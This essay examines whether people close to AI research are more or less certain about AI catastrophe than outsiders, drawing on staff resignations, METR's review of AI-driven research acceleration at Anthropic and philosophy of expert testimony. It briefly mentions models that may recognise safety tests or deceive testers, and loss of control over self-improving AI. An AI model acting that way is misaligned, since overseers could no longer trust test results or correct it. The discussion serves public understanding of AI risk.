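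Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". It is hard to say whether this means concern rises or falls with distance from the research, since senior staff know more about unreleased models and company plans but probably do less of the testing themselves. They may also be more concerned without being more certain.

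Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. People can want such tools without being sure they will be needed, so the letter is better evidence of worry than of certainty.

People who have worked on AI can also be sure and wrong. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. This second-hand story suggests that experience inside a lab doesn't always make people cautious.

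### A resignation about safety practice

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He worked between the people who tested the models and the readers who relied on the results. MacKenzie's managers saw missile figures without most of their history, but Robinson had to know the history of the test results to write his reports.

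A safety staffer who quit OpenAI argued in an essay for The Atlantic that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow planning at nuclear power plants. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working. His confident claim was about how the company operates, which he had watched for years, and a reader could accept it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

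OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The same week, it shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. This suggests that the tests sometimes affect decisions, though it doesn't answer Robinson's point that a company working by trial and error will discover some dangers too late.

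Robinson was one of several people to leave OpenAI's safety teams in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of ethics and of safety systems among the others. People leave jobs for many reasons, so the departures can't show how many of those who left shared his view.

### Insiders who sound calmer

According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that more powerful models tend to follow users' intentions better, even though the consequences can be worse when they don't. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI. But he is also worried about the risks. He described racing towards self-improving models as risky and favoured binding rules to slow companies down. Coxon complained that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which implies that he knew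 colleagues there who were less worried than he was.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team, both dismiss the danger of extinction. LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, but he thinks engineers will be able to design them to stay under control. He also thinks today's language models are not the way to build such machines.

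LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio are outspoken about the dangers of advanced AI. All three did research that current systems depend on, and Hinton and LeCun have both worked for large technology companies, so distance from the research can't explain why LeCun disagrees with the other two.

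Hinton, too, may be alarmed without being confident. The website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares puts Hinton's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 50 percent, while JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) gives 10 to 20 percent for a catastrophe within 30 years. The questions differ, and the lower number may allow for the views of less worried colleagues. A probability near 50 percent has an entropy of almost one bit, and 10 to 20 percent gives between 0.47 and 0.72 bits. By any of these figures, Hinton is much less certain than LeCun. Bengio has usually argued for precautions because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, an argument that depends on uncertainty.

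### METR's work inside Anthropic

Coxon and Hubinger knew Anthropic from the inside, but as employees they also had colleagues and careers to think about. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial of AI coding tools, had similar inside access without working for the company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since both Coxon and Hubinger were worried about AI that improves itself.

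METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

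The published estimate depends on an index that combines benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

Anthropic had published its own, lower-sounding estimate in August. The exact number mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. People with different access to the evidence described the acceleration in these ways:

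| Who | Evidence they had | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private August report | Its own data | Probably just below 2, but plausibly above |
| Anthropic, public August report | Its own data | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| METR, November | Much of Anthropic's data | Probably about 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Cotra | METR's published report | The threshold seems to have been crossed already |
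| Associated Press | METR's published report | "around twice as quickly" as a year ago |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger | METR's published report | "obviously happening" |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two versions of the August report. The private version put its central estimate of the speed-up at just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

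METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

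We can't tell whether the outsiders judged better than the producers, because this case has no measured answer to check them against, unlike the trial of coding tools. Anthropic's private estimate was also close to METR's. The largest difference was between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it told the public, and METR, as an outside evaluator, could reveal it because it had read both versions. METR's advantage was more its independence than better judgement, and it resembles the meteorologists who wanted a chance to check the climate models at NCAR.

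In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, because people inside the companies had been warning of one for some time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's estimate is right, the insiders' public warnings seem to have been more accurate than the expectations of well-informed outsiders.

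The people who saw the confidential evidence were also unsure what to make of it. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Their uncertainty supports the left side of MacKenzie's curve more directly than most of the surveys do, although it concerned the pace of research rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

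People who had read only the published report tended to write more firmly. An Associated Press story released the same day (AP, 2026) kept the word "around", but its summary left out "likely", the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz had already expected the result but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. These examples seem to show certainty increasing with distance from the research, but there are only a few of them, and the writers were not all answering exactly the same question.

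METR's access had limits. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

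An earlier review shows why METR might not simply ask the staff. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey's sample and framing were problems, and METR's previous research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions, a difficulty that the employees' closeness to the models did not remove.

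### Confident claims from outside

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a conditional claim with about as much certainty as possible. They think that companies using anything like current methods would lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but that governments could still prevent one from being built. They therefore consider extinction less likely overall than it would be if someone built a superintelligence. A survey that measured only the overall probability would make them look less certain than they are about their main claim.

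Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge on their website that many experts disagree about the risks of AI. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they contrast Hinton and Bengio with LeCun and Ng, and argue that such a split is a sign of an immature field. They say that nuclear physicists could not have built a bomb while still arguing about the basic properties of matter, but AI companies can build powerful systems they don't understand, so the disagreement is not reassuring. They add that the disagreement does not prove their thesis, and they advise readers to assess the arguments on both sides.

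Their point about immaturity is a good reason to worry, but it also makes near certainty harder to justify. If researchers understand so little about these systems, they should find it hard to rule out that controlling them will be easier than expected. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that ignorance doesn't make every outcome equally likely. Someone who assembles a rocket without understanding engines can be fairly sure that it won't reach the moon. This reply depends on whether building a safe superintelligence without understanding it is similarly unlikely to succeed, and experts disagree about that too.

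Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, confidently dismiss the prospect of human extinction from AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is nearly inevitable. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat predictions of extinction and promises of abundance as two forms of the same hype, and argue that both distract from harm that companies are already doing. A pollster who asked them whether AI was harmful would probably still count them among the most worried respondents.

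In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic's research has accelerated is therefore only indirect evidence against their forecast. In case they are wrong, they recommend policies that would make society more resilient under several possible futures. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, so it would be unfair to assign Narayanan and Kapoor an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) on that question.

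These commentators differ greatly in what they know first-hand, and none has an obvious place on MacKenzie's horizontal axis. Yudkowsky has never trained a leading model but has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, so he could count as either an outsider or one of the main producers of the relevant theory. Hanna has worked inside a large AI company and now campaigns against the industry's claims. Bender has contributed to research on language processing, and Kapoor and Narayanan both test AI systems and write about them.

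### Measuring certainty in the wording

Picking out quotations makes it easy to support any theory about who sounds sure. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, developed a more systematic method. They trained people to rate, on a six-point scale, how certain individual scientific findings sounded, and kept the ratings of 1,551 findings from news stories and paper abstracts. They then trained a language model to predict the ratings and applied it to about 431,000 findings.

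Counting hedges would have been a poor substitute for the researchers' model. The number of words such as "may" correlated at only 0.55 with how certain a finding sounded. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" is plainly uncertain but contains none of the hedges on the researchers' list. The model is also imperfect. Its predictions correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings, so it is more useful for comparing the averages of large groups than for judging one person's sentence.

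The researchers also separated aspects of certainty, including the probability of an outcome, the size of a number and how firmly the author frames the claim. In the post, Hubinger frames the claim firmly ("We really do earnestly believe") but leaves the probability open ("could kill all humans"). A reader who noticed only the firm framing would think Hubinger had few doubts.

Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in scientific abstracts with reports of the same findings in American news. They found that the news versions sounded less certain on average, even after allowing for the field, the journal and how easy the text was to read. Journalists often made numbers vaguer, with words such as "roughly", but tended to leave out the doubts scientists expressed. The Associated Press also left out METR's doubts about its own estimate.

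This result counts against the idea that findings always sound more certain as they pass from researchers to the public. But it covers only the step from abstract to news story, and researchers may already have left out many of their doubts when they wrote the abstract. Pei and Jurgens also matched findings by shared words, so they probably missed the stories in which journalists reworded claims most freely.

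Another of Pei and Jurgens's results fits MacKenzie better. Abstracts by larger teams sounded more certain, and they cite his 1998 article for the possible explanation that large teams include more authors who were far from the experiments. But large teams can also check their work more thoroughly and may choose questions with safer answers. The data can't separate these explanations.

Their study covered science in general, not AI risk. Applying the method to AI risk would require statements about the same claim by lab staff, academics and commentators in the same kind of publication. Coxon's social media post and his interview differ in tone, although they were only days apart.

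### Who speaks, and what it costs them

Even a perfect measure of wording would cover only people who spoke in public and were noticed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning spread when others had made similar ones. Hubinger's support seems to have helped, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). An engineer who posted that the chance of catastrophe was hard to estimate probably would not have attracted 115 million views, so readers probably overestimate how many insiders are confident.

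Confidentiality keeps other insiders quiet. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. Secrecy also makes warnings vaguer. Axios called the Anthropic researchers' statements "impossible to validate or appraise", even though its reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly worried.

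Money can give people a reason to play down AI risk or to exaggerate it. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote that OpenAI staff knew management wanted to silence people who left and could confiscate shares they had already earned. That would discourage criticism. But some critics think talk of extinction is a sales pitch, because it makes the products sound powerful and invites regulation that would protect the largest companies. In response, Coxon pointed out that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of his shares there. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, so it is unclear from his finances whether he had anything to gain.

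People who resign are also unusual, since those who stay may be less worried or may believe they can do more good from inside. Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic and said the company was trying its best. Their disagreement over whether to leave doesn't seem to come from different views of how dangerous AI might be.

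Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks and can be sued for leaving one out, so a prospectus may be more cautious than a product launch. Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, less than three months after it had put the speed-up below a factor of two in its public risk report. The change probably came partly from new models and evidence, but the risk of being sued may also have contributed.

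## What a speaker's distance from the research tells a listener

If MacKenzie's curve describes AI, the people who rely on the research without doing it are the surest about where AI will lead. Someone who can't follow the technical arguments might want to trust those people less, because they don't know the caveats. A columnist may learn that a model passed a safety test without learning that the testers had only a week, or that they suspected the model had recognised the test. The columnist then has little chance of noticing when the reassuring conclusion is wrong, and will probably repeat it either way.

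### What an endorsement is worth

A listener can treat testimony as evidence, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman did in *Experts* (2001), and estimate the probability that the speaker would endorse a claim if it were true and the probability that they would endorse it if it were false. The endorsement supports the claim only if the first probability is higher.

Take the claim that a company's new model will refuse dangerous requests, and a listener who thinks it equally likely to be true or false. The figures are invented:

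| Speaker | Endorses it if true | Endorses it if false | Listener's probability after an endorsement | Listener's probability if the speaker holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-distance speaker | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Producer | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Producer with a financial interest | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |

Across 100 cases where the claim is true and 100 where it is false, the middle-distance speaker endorses it in 90 of the true cases and 70 of the false ones. The claim is therefore true in 56 percent of the cases this speaker endorses, barely above the 50 percent the listener started with. The producer endorses it in 60 of the true cases and 20 of the false ones, which gives 75 percent. But the middle-distance speaker's silence is stronger evidence against the claim than the producer's, because someone who usually endorses such claims has probably heard a reason to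 doubt this one if they hold back.

The last row shows a hypothetical producer who owns shares in the company and therefore endorses the claim in half the cases where they would otherwise have stayed silent. Their endorsement is now barely stronger evidence than the columnist's. Their silence still lowers the probability to 33 percent, because the shares halve the chance of silence whether the claim is true or false. If the producer gained from alarm instead, their silence would be weaker evidence, but their endorsement would be as strong as before.

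Goldman gives an example of how an interest can influence research. In a study of research on new cancer drugs, 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so the gap doesn't measure bias exactly, but it does give readers a reason to ask who paid for the research.

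The figures in the table cannot be derived from the certainty trough, which would show that the middle-distance speaker endorses more claims than the producer, but not how many of those endorsements are wrong. If four out of five claims about a technology were true, someone could endorse four out of five without making a mistake. The table also assumes that producers are better at telling true claims from false ones, which Lahsen's climate modellers give some reason to doubt. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, and that experts have much the same biases. If that holds for AI risk, a listener would gain little from preferring either speaker.

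Several weak opinions can add up to strong evidence, but only if the speakers are at least partly independent. If ten middle-distance speakers reached their views separately and all endorsed the claim, the listener's probability would rise to about 93 percent. Five of them would be enough to outweigh one producer. If nine of the ten were repeating the other one, the probability would stay at 56 percent. Goldman compares such people to a guru's followers, who would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong. Commentators who have all read the same interview with a lab researcher are in a similar position. Engineers at one company who have all seen the same test results are too, to some extent.

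### People who see more of the whole

The best defence of the middle-distance speaker is that producers may know only a small part of the subject. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) describes the search for gravitational waves as a project in which specialists each learn one or two narrow practical tasks and coordinate their work by talking. Their managers have to choose between technologies they have not worked on, and one manager told Collins that people who were very good in the lab "no longer have their arms around it all" once a project grew. But a scientist on the project complained that after two years the project manager still didn't know what detecting the waves involved.

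Collins and Evans distinguish between people with contributory expertise, who can do the research, and people with only interactional expertise, who can't but may still be able to make sound technical judgements about it. Collins tested his own interactional expertise by answering seven non-mathematical technical questions about gravitational waves, which a physicist in the field also answered. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which were his, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

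The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* was bothered by the test's ban on mathematics and argued that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a fluent sociologist. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) reports a second test, in which specialists marked the answers and Collins scored nearly as well as a panel of gravitational wave physicists and clearly better than physicists from other fields. The reviewer could still be right about refereeing, which may require checking a calculation. But for discussing the state of a field, years of conversation with its specialists seem to help more than general training in physics.

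A journalist who has talked to lab staff every week for years has probably heard most of the caveats, so the argument about lost caveats hardly applies. It applies much better to someone who follows AI only through published papers. Collins points out that specialists ignore some papers that look like all the others in a journal, and that an outsider can't tell which. A listener therefore has good reason to trust the journalist more, even though both people are at middle distance by job title.

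### Which questions lab work bears on

Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that companies will build an AI far more capable than people, a 25 percent chance that it would then act against its makers' wishes, and a 50 percent chance that nobody would stop it in time. Multiplying the three gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The engineer's work is directly relevant to the first figure, and relevant to the second to the extent that existing models resemble later ones. It has little to do with the third, which depends on governments, armies, company boards and the public. If the third figure should be 10 percent instead of 50, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent, even though the engineer has made no technical mistake.

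An engineer can have contributory expertise on whether a model deceives its testers but none on how a government would respond to the news. The opposite may be true of a scholar of international security.

Collins and Evans say that specialists can expect to settle some disputes eventually, such as whether a genetically modified potato harms rats' stomachs. They contrast these with disputes in what they call reflexive historical sciences, which study a single course of events, such as global warming, that people's own decisions will alter. They argue that these questions need expertise in politics and policy as well as in the natural science. AI catastrophe looks like a question of this kind, since people who heed a warning about it may prevent it.

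According to a 2008 review in *American Scientist*, the scheme in Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* works when one specialty is clearly relevant but less well when several compete. American judges faced this problem in lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that some people blamed for birth defects. They had to decide whether to hear from epidemiologists, chemists, animal researchers or people who pooled earlier studies. Someone listening to opinions about AI similarly has to decide which specialties are relevant before asking who is close to the research.

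How much risk a society should accept is not a technical question. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the farms of the Cumbrian sheep farmers just before the Chernobyl disaster. The financiers would gain the owners' rights overnight, but only the farmers would know anything about the sheep. Citizens who know nothing about machine learning can likewise have as much right as an engineer to say what risk they will accept.

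### The same discount for alarm and dismissal

A listener who discounts confident people at middle distance has to do so whichever side they are on. If one speaker says AI will cause a catastrophe and another says it won't, and the figures in the first row of the table apply to both, their statements cancel out and leave the listener's original estimate unchanged.

Discounting a speaker also doesn't justify moving to the opposite view. A listener who starts with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe should move to about 6 percent after a middle-distance speaker's warning, or about 14 percent after a producer's. Confident denials, given the same weight, would lower the estimate to about 4 percent and 2 percent respectively. A listener who ignores middle-distance speakers completely stays at 5 percent whatever they say.

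Listening only to producers would not settle the matter either, because Hinton and LeCun disagree. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to reach more. By that definition, if the two men's beliefs about AI risk conflict widely enough, at most one of them is an expert on it, and a listener can't yet tell which. Collins defines an expert as someone who has learned a specialty from the people who practise it. Both men are experts in that sense, but this doesn't imply that they are right about AI risk.

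### When the origin of a belief is evidence

Rejecting a claim because of who made it risks the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) connects the idea with Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between how people discover something and how they justify it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a clear example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco industry later used this history against smoking bans. The history is irrelevant because anyone can now check the evidence without relying on those scientists.

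Arguments about AI deserve to be judged on their merits when a listener is able to assess them. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), critics of the concern about extinction have made their case largely in the media, and few scholarly publications develop it rigorously. The paper sets out three of their main arguments and evaluates them rather than dismissing the critics for that reason.

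Boudry thinks a claim's origins matter when there is no solid independent evidence. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you should take the claim less seriously. For most listeners, AI risk falls between this case and the harm from smoking, for which there is solid independent evidence. They can follow some of the arguments but have to take the rest on trust, and the speaker's contacts, shareholdings and distance from the research are evidence only about the part they take on trust.

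Learning that a belief has a bad origin usually only removes support for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, notes that a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers at random, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so learning that a belief came from one doesn't show that the belief is false. A speaker's endorsement counts against a claim only if the speaker endorses false claims more often than true ones. Klement's examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. A commentator who has only lost the caveats is not that unreliable, so their endorsement doesn't count against the claim.

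Klement also discusses arguments that use people's belief in a claim as evidence for the claim. When Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, some readers presumably reasoned that insiders would not believe this unless they had seen something alarming. A fair reply is to offer another explanation for the belief, such as that people who already expected AI to be dangerous were more likely to take jobs studying it. This weakens the inference from the insiders' belief but does not affect any other evidence of danger. A sceptic who points out that most academics doubt current methods will lead to AGI is open to the same kind of reply, since academics may have their own reasons for hoping that other methods matter.

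Goldman thinks track records may be a listener's best guide. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see who was right. Predictions about what AI models will be able to do become checkable in the same way, but nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. Goldman also suggests watching whether one side can answer the other's objections, though he warns that practised debaters can seem better informed than they are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether listeners can reliably improve their judgement by assessing rival experts.

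### Doubt and precaution

An engineer can be unsure whether AI will cause a catastrophe and still worry about it, though a listener may take the doubt for a lack of worry. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, for example, may want to spend a great deal on preventing it. Similarly, a family who expected to stay dry this winter but thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a flood would still carry the furniture upstairs.

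Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on how far it lowers the risk. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, whether from 10 percent to 8 or from 90 to 88, is worth paying for if the catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as the cost of the precaution. Someone who is 99 percent sure of catastrophe and thinks nothing can prevent it has no reason to pay for precautions. So people who are more certain of disaster don't always support precautions more.

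The size of the estimate still matters. If the true risk is 1 percent and the precaution again removes a fifth of it, the catastrophe would have to be 500 times as bad as the cost to justify the precaution. Human extinction would easily meet even that condition, so critics can fairly object that a guess nobody can check would justify almost any expense. A precaution can also do harm, for instance by delaying a useful medicine, and the engineer may be just as unsure about that.

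Collins and Evans observe that politics moves faster than scientists reach agreement, so governments often have to act before doubts are resolved. When a law comes to a vote, an engineer who puts the risk at 10 percent and a campaigner who puts it at 95 percent may both support it.
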